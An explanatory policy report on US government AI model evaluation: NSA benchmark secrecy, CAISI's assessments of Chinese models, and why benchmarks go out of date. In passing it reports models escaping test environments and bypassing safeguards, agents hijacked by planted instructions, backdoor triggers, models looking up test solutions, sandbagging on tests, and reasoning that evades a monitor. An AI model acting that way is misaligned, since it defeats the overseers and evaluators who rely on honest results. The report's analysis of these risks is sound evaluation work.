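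The case for secrecy also depends on people with security clearances being able to catch the benchmark's mistakes. They will surely catch some, but *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* reports that most staff at AI companies don't have clearances. The engineers who know a model best may therefore never see the tasks it failed. Hickok adds that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office.

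Mistakes in the benchmark could lead to a wrong designation. Suppose the benchmark has 100 tasks and the threshold is 60%, but eight tasks are broken and no model can solve them. A model that solves 62% of the working tasks would score about 57% (0.62 × 92 ≈ 57). The NSA would conclude that the model isn't covered, although it would be above the threshold if all the tasks worked.

Luck can also cause a wrong designation. Suppose all 100 tasks work and a model solves such tasks 56% of the time. It still has about a 24% chance of scoring 60 or more. With 400 tasks, the chance of reaching 60% falls to about 6%. A developer who knew that its model had scored 61 on only 100 tasks could reasonably ask for a second test, but one who hears only "covered" can't tell whether the result was close.

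These arguments therefore give the government a strong reason to hide the test items, a weaker one to hide the exact threshold and no reason to hide the procedure. It could publish the number of tasks, the kinds of skill they test and the margin of error without revealing the tasks themselves.

### Who checks the NSA's work

Even if the tasks have to stay secret, people who didn't write them can check them. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation. An official in that position has little reason to look for mistakes in the standard, and nobody else with the right expertise is able to look for them.

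Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. These centers work for the government under special long-term agreements that restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. They already have secure facilities and staff who know both AI and cybersecurity. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

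An extra assessor takes time and money, as Liu acknowledges, and 30 days is already short. The centers could save time by checking each version of the benchmark once, before the NSA uses it, instead of rechecking every model's result. Their independence is a more serious problem, because several of the centers Liu suggests work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would be less independent of the NSA than of the developers, but they would still be more likely to find eight broken tasks than the people who wrote those tasks.

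Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organization does, which might include running a power grid or a hospital network. Without such criteria, an administration could favor its friends. Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, imagines the government giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election while refusing the Democrats. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would find it hard to detect if the criteria were secret.

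Some members of Congress want civilian agencies to have a larger role. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the proposed FRONTIER Act, told Nolan's readers that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". On 13 October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to two of Trump's senior AI officials. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, the senators were concerned about tens of thousands of incidents, which companies and researchers were examining, in which models had escaped their test environments, bypassed safeguards or taken other unexpected actions.

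Cantwell and Rounds asked the administration to:

- have CAISSI lead the writing of measurable safety and security standards, including standards for the environments in which developers test their models;
- give CAISSI enough money and expertise to keep up with new models;
- test models at CAISSI, the Energy Department and the national laboratories for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and for attempts to escape from test environments;
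- open testing to universities, independent research organizations and qualified companies.

The last request would change the most. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that auditors chosen by the AI companies now do almost all outside testing. One of these auditors is METR, a research organization that investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that OpenAI had invited it to investigate, and nondisclosure agreements limit what METR's researchers can say.

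But under the senators' plan, CAISSI would both write standards and test models, so the problem Liu sees at the NSA could reappear at CAISSI. More outside testers would help only if they could see enough of the standard to challenge it and could publish without a developer's permission.

### The pause in CAISI's reports

CAISI had been publishing some of its findings when Trump signed the order. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had directed the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's summary of the report. CAISI was to continue testing and sharing its results within the government. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the order gave a new group work that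 CAISI was already doing.

In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross and Trump's science adviser to let CAISI publish as much as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd supported the NSA's role but argued that outside researchers build on open findings and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

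It is unclear what the pause covered. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained in a letter on 13 August that CAISI was no longer publishing its results on Chinese models. Yet his letter also cites the July assessment of Kimi K3 by CAISI and UK AISI. Officials may have exempted foreign models, approved this assessment as an exception, or found it hard to hold back a joint report with Britain. The pause evidently didn't cover guidance on methods, since NIST released its uplift draft in November.

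The effect on American models is even harder to judge. The evaluations that NIST lists from 2026 are all of Chinese models, so the center may have had few plans to publish results on American ones anyway. If officials did exempt foreign models, the public would learn about the weaknesses of Chinese models but not those of the American models that most federal agencies use. VA, for example, could not read about the model in its own chatbot, though it could read about Kimi K3, which it is unlikely to buy.

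### How voluntary is the program?

Two events in June 2026 made many people doubt that developers have a free choice. Five senators listed the dates in a letter (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026).

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026). The ban included foreign employees inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. The department cited a national security concern but didn't disclose what it was. The senators say officials later described it as a narrow jailbreak. The department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

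Also on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. The company said it had shown the government its plans and that the government had asked for the limit. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), written for Lawfare, Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner explains in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that no single step amounts to licensing, but together the steps let the government determine which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Conner also argues that a company would find it hard to refuse a request after seeing what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning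 think tank, reaches much the same conclusion.

The GPT-5.6 release supports this argument more strongly than the Commerce Department's action does. Commerce acted under export-control law rather than Trump's order, and the reported reason was a jailbreak, not a refusal to share the models. Its action shows that the government will stop a release that worries it, but doesn't show that it punishes companies for staying out of the program. The GPT-5.6 release looks more like licensing, because OpenAI showed the government a finished model, limited the release at its request and launched broadly after the government approved. Both events happened before officials had finished the framework, so they may not be typical of how it works now.

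The administration can fairly reply that the order does not legally require any developer to submit a model. It may also have had good reasons to worry about these models. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, Conner accepts that another administration might have taken similar action against Mythos, and Anthropic itself has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments.

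But a good licensing law would also protect the companies. It would state what a model has to do to pass, how soon officials must decide, and how a developer can appeal. The five senators asked the administration for all of these on 3 August. They also asked how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak, which a developer can probably fix, from a capability that creates an unacceptable risk. They argued that unpredictable restrictions may push customers toward Chinese models, and asked the administration to work with Congress on a statute.

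The program is therefore voluntary in law, but a leading developer can't safely assume it may ignore a request. The best evidence against Conner's view would be a developer that declined a review, released a powerful model and suffered no consequences. Outsiders can't look for such a case because they don't know which developers have agreed to take part. The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wants access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were participating (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

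### A hard case: a small developer

A hypothetical company with 30 employees has built a closed model that is excellent at finding security flaws in hospital software but mediocre at most other things. Nobody invited the company to the White House in August, and it wants to release the model next week.

The company can't tell whether the model is covered. Coverage under the order depends on a threshold the company can't see, and under the framework as Axios describes it, on whether a model that is good at only one thing can be "state-of-the-art." Axios also reports that many companies with less advanced systems will probably be left out, but that isn't a guarantee.

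Suppose a 30-day wait would cost the company $600,000 in salaries and lost sales. If it released the model now and the government forced a withdrawal, it would lose $8 million in contracts. Releasing now costs less on average if the chance of a forced withdrawal is below 7.5%, because 0.075 × $8 million is $600,000. But the company can't estimate that chance without knowing the threshold or how strictly officials apply it. Its decision will therefore depend on how cautious its owner is, not on whether the NSA wants to see the model first.

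The owner could ask the government, since the framework is supposed to let developers do so. But the public rules don't say whom a small company should contact or how soon it would get an answer. If its staff have no clearances, the government may also give no reasons for its answer.

The company could also avoid the review by publishing the model's weights, since open models are reportedly outside the framework. But criminals could then download the model, and nobody could withdraw it. The program is meant to give defenders a head start, but it would have encouraged a release that gave attackers access on the first day.

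Nolan found that some companies that already publish their weights, by contrast, are unsure whether they could submit a model at all and fear that customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models. The coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly argues that a framework shared only with the largest companies may entrench their models.

The government could solve much of this without revealing the threshold. It could choose a public test, such as ExploitBench, and announce that no model scoring below 20% is covered. A small developer could run the test in a few days and release its model if it scored below that level. A developer with a higher score would have to ask whether its model is covered, and the government could promise an answer within ten days. Attackers would learn only that the real threshold is somewhere above the 20% level. That figure would need regular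 review, because an unusual score may become ordinary within a year.

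## Assessing AI models from China

None of the five developers that have testing agreements with CAISI is Chinese, so the center has to assess Chinese models without their makers' help. It can do this because many of the leading ones are open-weight models, which anyone can download. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI ran a downloaded copy on its own cloud servers and sent no questions to Z.ai, the Beijing company that developed the model.

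Z.ai therefore couldn't refuse the test, watch it or substitute a version that behaved better. But the testers learned nothing about how Z.ai runs the model for its own customers. Testers also need a model's weights to work this way. When CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, Moonshot AI hadn't yet published the weights, and the hosting arrangement limited the two institutes to a selection of cyber tests, according to NIST.

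Evaluators also have more to investigate in Chinese models than in American ones. Besides capability and security weaknesses, CAISI's mandate covers hidden behavior, foreign influence and how widely people use the models. AGORA's copy of the Action Plan calls for research on the models' "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and for publishing evaluations "as appropriate".

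Hidden behavior is the hardest to test for. Suppose a developer trained a model to write insecure code whenever a request contained a certain three-word phrase. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 125 trillion possible phrases, and a tester who tried 1,000 a second would need about 4,000 years to try them all. Researchers who have the model's weights can look for signs of such a backdoor inside the network, but finding none doesn't prove that none exists. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 includes no backdoor test.

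### The assessments so far

CAISI published its first assessment on 30 September 2025, comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's models did even worse on security. With a common jailbreak, the most secure of them answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that model were also 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted for them to find. Even so, downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

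CAISI (2025) next evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and found it the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. On Cybench, the set of security puzzles, both models scored 40%, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 73.5%. Few people had adopted Kimi K2 Thinking a month after its release, when it had a tenth of the downloads that DeepSeek's R1 had a month after its own release.

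In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. According to DeepSeek's own results, the model matched American models that were about two months old, but CAISI judged it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

The GLM-5.2 assessment followed in July. The table shows some of GLM-5.2's scores, in percent, next to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

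| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 21 | not tested | 38 | 41 | 57 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (security puzzles) | 39 | 32 (estimated) | 48 | 71 | 66 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 42 | 44 | 61 | 78 | 80 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 91 | 90 | 91 | 96 | 93 |
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics) | 98 | 96 | 96 | 99 | 95 |

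GLM-5.2 was about as good as the American models at science questions and mathematics but far behind them at cyber and software tasks. It refused most of 30 plainly malicious cyber requests but never refused in ten tasks that asked it to develop an exploit step by step.

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came a week later. The model failed to run arbitrary code on the target in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the strongest models succeeded in 20 on average. UK AISI also tested it on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no defenders.

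Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. It held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that a CAISI assessment published on 17 September found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In their own tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked against safeguarded Claude models. They published these results through Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai.

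The security firm Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 and found that it completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)). Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation on 30 October that rated GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code at more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

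### Which results compare over time

CAISI changed many of its tests between September 2025 and July 2026.

| Test | DeepSeek, Sept. 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, Dec. 2025 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, GPQA, SMT 2025 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Cybench, CVE-Bench | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench | no | no | yes | yes | no |
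| ExploitBench | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Hijacking and jailbreaking | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Chinese government positions | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Cost | yes | no | yes | no | no |

Readers can compare science scores across all the evaluations because each used GPQA, on which the best Chinese score rose from about 81% to 84%, 90% and then 91%. The cyber test changed, so DeepSeek V3.1's 40% on Cybench and V4 Pro's 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond don't show whether DeepSeek's models got worse at hacking.

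A test can change while keeping its name. CAISI added questions to its political test before it tested Kimi K2 Thinking and warned that the scores couldn't be compared with the earlier ones for DeepSeek. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in the assessment of GLM-5.2 and 24% in the assessment of Kimi K3, published six days later. A gap of two or three points between two models' scores in different reports is therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

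Neither the V4 Pro nor the GLM-5.2 assessment includes the political test, although the Action Plan specifically asked for that research. Agencies have no published CAISI score for either model's political content.

### Calculating a lag in months

CAISI's statement that V4 Pro is "about 8 months" behind combines several calculations.

First, CAISI estimates each model's ability, using the same basic formula as Keller and colleagues. For V4 Pro, it used results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It then converts ability to a scale on which each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times V4 Pro's (10^(460/400)). On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

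Next, CAISI plots the models' abilities against their release dates. It draws one straight line through the American models that set a new record when they came out, and another through the Chinese ones. The lag is roughly how long ago the American line reached the Chinese model's current level of ability.

The result depends on what the scale includes. CAISI gave each of the five fields equal weight for V4 Pro. The model would have looked nearly level with GPT-5.5 if CAISI had counted only mathematics, and further behind if it had counted only cyber. Using a single ability score also means assuming that models that do poorly on one kind of task will do poorly on similar tasks, but a developer can train a model to be unusually good at one thing. A release date is only a rough guide to when a company had the ability, because companies may use a model internally for months before releasing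 it.

A lag in months is also a poor measure of the size of the gap. Suppose American models improve by 50 points a month and a Chinese model is 400 points, or eight months, behind. If the American models start improving by 100 points a month and the gap grows to 500 points, the lag falls to five months. Someone who saw only the lag would conclude that China was catching up, even though the gap had grown by 100 points.

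GLM-5.2 may be a real case of this. CAISI found its cyber abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released only four months earlier. But Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, scored nearly three times as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. Officials can use the gap in months to estimate how long defenders have to prepare, and the gap in scores to judge how much better American models are.

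Other estimates are similar. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) matches each open model with a closed one that performs about as well, then counts the months between their releases. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short cyber tasks and just under seven on the simulated company network, where UK AISI considers its evidence weaker. The institute measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. It says it probably underestimates open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an index built by the research group Epoch AI. The two groups used different tests, so these results don't show that the gap has widened since GLM-5.2.

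### Scoring hijacked agents and political answers

To test for hijacking, CAISI gives a model a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents, and asks it to do ordinary work. One item contains a hidden instruction, perhaps to send the user's password to a stranger. The score is the share of cases in which the model carries out the attacker's task.

Attacks that fool one model may fail on another, so CAISI tries 31 publicly known attacks on each model. It uses practice cases to pick the most effective attack for each situation, then measures that attack on fresh cases. Scoring it on the same cases would make an attack that succeeded by chance look more effective than it was.

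None of these public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that kept rewriting its attack to suit the model. GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open models CAISI tested, but not as long as the American models. The second test matters more to VA because a criminal who wants veterans' records will also keep trying.

In the simpler political test, CAISI asks questions on subjects where the Chinese government has established positions and counts how many of those positions each answer supports. If a question comes with four talking points and the answer repeats one, it scores 25%. The average across all questions is the "CCP alignment score". Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, so an office using the model to translate Chinese news has more reason for concern than one using it to answer letters in English.

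A high score for repeating a government's talking points doesn't always mean that a model is wrong, because talking points can be true. Testers can limit this problem by counting only false or misleading ones, as CAISI did when it found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many as American models did. They should also report refusals separately, because a model that refuses to discuss a massacre repeats no talking points about it but still censors the subject.

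### Is the evaluator neutral?

CAISI has a stake in the outcome of these evaluations. Its mandate on NIST's website includes helping to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards, and Lutnick announced the first DeepSeek results with the words "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". A skeptic could reasonably suspect that the center chooses tests and comparisons to suit that message.

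How cheap V4 Pro looks depends heavily on which American model it is compared with. CAISI looked for one that did about as well on public benchmarks and didn't cost much more per word. Only GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, qualified. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more. UK AISI instead compared V4 Pro with Anthropic's larger Opus 4.5, which had similar ability on its cyber tasks. V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task, about 98% less than Opus at $12.50. Both comparisons are defensible, and CAISI published its selection rule.

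The safeguard tests have a similar problem. CAISI tested American models with their developers' usual filters and Chinese models without any added filters. That comparison is fair for someone choosing between buying an American service and running a Chinese model without added filters. But it can't show which company trained its model to be safer, because the American results also reflect the filters.

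Private test items also invite suspicion. V4 Pro looked roughly level with American models on the tests DeepSeek chose but did worse on some of CAISI's, including PortBench, which outsiders can't inspect. CAISI replies that it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't choose the ones V4 Pro did badly on. It also reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. V4 Pro also did much worse than GPT-5.5 on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. CAISI could reduce the doubt further by letting an outside group run PortBench under a confidentiality agreement.

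Cheating can also distort the comparison. In the transcript review described earlier, two OpenAI models looked up Cybench solutions, GPT-5 three times and o3 once. NIST found no such case among the DeepSeek models it checked. Even if each of GPT-5's three cases had gained it a whole task out of 40, they would account for only 7.5 points of its 33.5-point lead over DeepSeek V3.1.

CAISI has also published results that don't fit Lutnick's message. It found V4 Pro good value, GLM-5.2 fairly hard to hijack and Kimi K2 Thinking relatively uncensored in English. The British institute, which has no mandate to promote American technology, measures similar lags. This is good evidence that the center isn't distorting its results.

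Bias is more likely in CAISI's choice of what to study. Its political test covers only the Chinese government's positions, so it can't show whether an American model favors the US government's. Reporting only on Chinese models also makes them look uniquely flawed. Before each test, CAISI could publish the rule it will use to choose comparison models. It could also ask the British or Japanese institute to repeat a few of the tests.

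### A hard case: a Chinese model on American servers

Suppose a contractor offers VA a tool that summarizes veterans' letters. The contractor built it by retraining GLM-5.2 on old benefits letters, and it runs on servers in Virginia. Congress has banned some Chinese developers' AI at the Pentagon, but assume the rules and the contract allow VA to use this model.

VA might not know which model it was buying, because the contractor may have renamed the model after retraining it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy but that much of this use is hard to track. VA's contract should therefore require the contractor to identify the original model and version.

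CAISI tested GLM-5.2 using downloaded weights on American servers, which is close to the contractor's setup. Findings about Z.ai's own service would be much less relevant to the contractor.

| Finding | Does it apply to the contractor's tool? |
|---|---|
| Capability | Mostly, if the contractor uses the same version and similar settings. Retraining may change it. |
| Resistance to hijacking | As a starting point. The contractor's filters may help, and retraining may hurt. |
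| Weak safeguards | Yes, but they matter less if only VA staff can use the tool. |
| Political content | Partly. Training puts it in the weights, but retraining can change it. |
| A backdoor, if there is one | Probably, since it would be in the weights. |
| Z.ai's access to users' data | No, provided the tool sends nothing to Z.ai. |
| Z.ai's filters, prices and outages | No. The contractor supplies its own filters and pays for its own servers. |
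| Unannounced updates by Z.ai | No. The copy stays the same until the contractor changes it, but it gets no automatic fixes either. |

Small differences in setup can change a model's scores. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own users. The model's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplied. The contractor should repeat a few of CAISI's public tests to check that its copy behaves like the one CAISI tested.

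Retraining is the biggest reason for VA to run its own tests. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, a Muslim minority in China. A version that someone else had retrained said that evidence showed the camps existed. If retraining can remove a behavior that ingrained, it can also remove GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking, so VA should repeat the hijacking tests on the finished tool.

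VA should also cut the tool's servers off from the internet, except for the connections the tool needs. A backdoor then couldn't send veterans' records abroad, but it could still make the tool omit a sentence from a summary when a letter contained a rare phrase. VA would be unlikely to find that phrase by checking summaries at random, so staff should read the original letter before they decide anything that depends on it. If VA wants the tool so that staff can stop reading the letters, it should choose a model whose origins it trusts more.

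## Why evaluations go out of date

An evaluation is out of date when testers can still run it but its result no longer supports the decision they built it for. For example, VA could test the contractor's summarizing tool in January, find that it resists every known hijacking attack, and give it access to veterans' records. By December the same test would probably give the same result, but criminals would have had eleven months to invent new attacks.

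Whether a test is out of date depends on the decision it informs. Suppose three chatbots each get 98% of VA's current payment rates right on a test. The test still shows whether a chatbot can quote the rates, but VA needs another test to pick the best of the three.

### Scores near the ceiling

A benchmark is saturated when models score so high that testers can no longer use it to tell them apart. This happened to FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, in about a year. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) describes the benchmark's first three tiers as 300 research-level problems that can take experts hours or days. The fourth tier is harder. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 Pro solved six of the tier's 48 problems, or 13%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of its new model,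 reports that the model scored 98% on a revised version of the tier.

Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review of AI forecasts, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that models had reached 94% on FrontierMath as a whole by September. Todd had expected more progress than most forecasters, but he predicted only 32% by the end of the year.

OpenAI's models have become better at mathematics. GPT-6 Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, when the best earlier result was 240. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the solutions to 28 of the 48 hardest problems, so a skeptic might suspect that its models had learned those solutions, but the prime number proof was new mathematics. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Burnham, 2026) explains that for its next test, Epoch AI chose 68 problems that nobody had solved by August 2026.

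A saturated test can hide large differences between models. Six leading models in OpenAI's announcement scored between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA-Diamond, the set of science questions. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 95.3%, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 93.7%. But on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents at a computer's command line, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 19.1%. The benchmarks measure different skills, so these results don't contradict each other, but an agency that chose a model for technical work by its GPQA score could easily choose the weaker one.

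The same ceiling is part of the reason why Chinese models looked so close to American ones at science in CAISI's assessments.

### Answers that leak into training

SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether agents can fix real bugs, was the standard measure of coding ability until early 2026. Its 500 problems come from 12 public code repositories that many developers also train their models on. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it.

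OpenAI's staff used one model to question three others about the problems. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number.

OpenAI also audited 138 problems that one of its older models often failed. Experienced engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some of the automated checks rejected correct repairs, for example because they did not use a specific function name that the problem never mentioned.

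These two faults make a high score hard to interpret. The auditors found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every problem except these would score about 84%, and the best models already scored 80.9%. Above 84%, a model would gain mainly by remembering answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning shows that it remembered a required name from the software's release notes.

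CAISI still used SWE-bench Verified in its assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, published in May and July. Keeping an old test makes it easier to compare new models with earlier ones, but the comparison is misleading if one developer's training data contained more of the answers than another's.

SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement OpenAI had recommended, didn't last long either. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws its recommendation. Some checks were too strict, and others were so loose that incomplete repairs passed.

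Cyber tests have the same problem, because security researchers publish the flaws they find. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which CAISI had used to assess Chinese models two months earlier. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have learned about the flaws in the test during training, so it built a second version of the test from flaws found between June and August 2026.

| | ExploitBench | New version, with flaws from June to August 2026 |
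|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |

Leaked answers may not explain the whole drop, since the newer flaws could also be harder to exploit. But Astra's score is about 1.3 times Sol's on the old version of the test and seven times Sol's on the new one, so an official who saw only the old scores would badly underestimate how much had changed.

### Better use of the same model

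A test result can go out of date even if the model doesn't change, because people learn to get better results from it. In October 2026, the First Proof project gave AI systems ten research problems in mathematics and had experts grade the answers. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven, at a cost of $36. ProofCouncil, a system built around Astra that uses much more computing time, solved nine at a cost of $1,888 (First Proof, 2026). Two problems out of ten is a small difference, but an evaluator who had tested only Astra on its own would have underestimated what people could do with it.

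Better elicitation mostly affects negative findings. If testers report that a model can't write a working exploit, someone may get the same model to write one a month later by running it with better software.

Prices also change. In First Proof's previous round, running OpenAI's model directly cost $117, and the model solved two fewer problems. If testers set a budget of $100 per task because a lone attacker might spend that much, they should therefore expect the same $100 to buy an attacker more by the time of later tests.

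Evaluators' own tools also improve. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that in February 2026 the group significantly upgraded the software it uses to run that benchmark. A model's score might rise after such an upgrade even if its developer had not changed the model.

### A different model with the same name

Officials usually identify a model by its product name, but one name can cover several versions. According to a footnote in OpenAI's announcement, the results for "GPT-5.6 Sol" are for the version that software developers and some OpenAI products use, and the version in ordinary ChatGPT conversations is "slightly different". An agency that used the published scores to choose the chat version for its staff would be relying on tests of a different version.

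In this case, both versions were available at once and OpenAI disclosed the difference. VA would have more trouble noticing a change if a vendor replaced the model behind its benefits chatbot overnight and kept the name. GSA's new contract clause might not require the vendor to report the replacement if the new model gave better answers to most questions and worse ones only about burial allowances.

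### From answering questions to taking actions

Suppose the old version of VA's chatbot explained how to claim a burial allowance, and the new version fills in the form and submits it. The new version may still answer 97% of VA's 500 test questions correctly, but that score can't show whether it submits the right form for the right person, or submits it twice.

Models can be much better at answering questions than at carrying out tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 96% on GPQA-Diamond but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well models do tasks on a computer and gives partial credit for unfinished ones. OpenAI still recommends Astra for filling in online forms and updating customer records, which is close to the work VA would want done.

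Attackers are also using AI agents. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, describes a June 2026 case in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026). Someone set up several AI agents that searched security research for new attack techniques, tried them against security products and reported which ones worked. A benchmark of single questions about malicious software would reveal little about a model's ability to run such a process. GAO also found that no widely accepted criteria exist for assessing what generative AI can do in cyber attack or defense, so agencies don't have an agreed replacement for such benchmarks.

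### Models that recognize a test

A test result also misleads if the model recognized that it was being tested and behaved differently for that reason, for example by deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

In 2025, METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in, had another AI review GPT-5's written reasoning for signs that the model was holding back on purpose. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped show that this was unlikely, though it also found many cases of cheating.

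This check works only if a model's written reasoning shows what it is doing. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's in tests where it instructed the model to evade monitoring. Astra still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning it needed for complex tasks, so the method still has some use. But finding no problems with this check is weaker evidence for Astra than it was for GPT-5.

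### The pace of models and the pace of procedure

METR measures progress with a "time horizon." Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task that an AI agent is predicted to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. A model with a two-hour horizon would complete about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours.

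In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in November that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives METR's earlier estimate, for 2019 to 2025, as a doubling every seven months.

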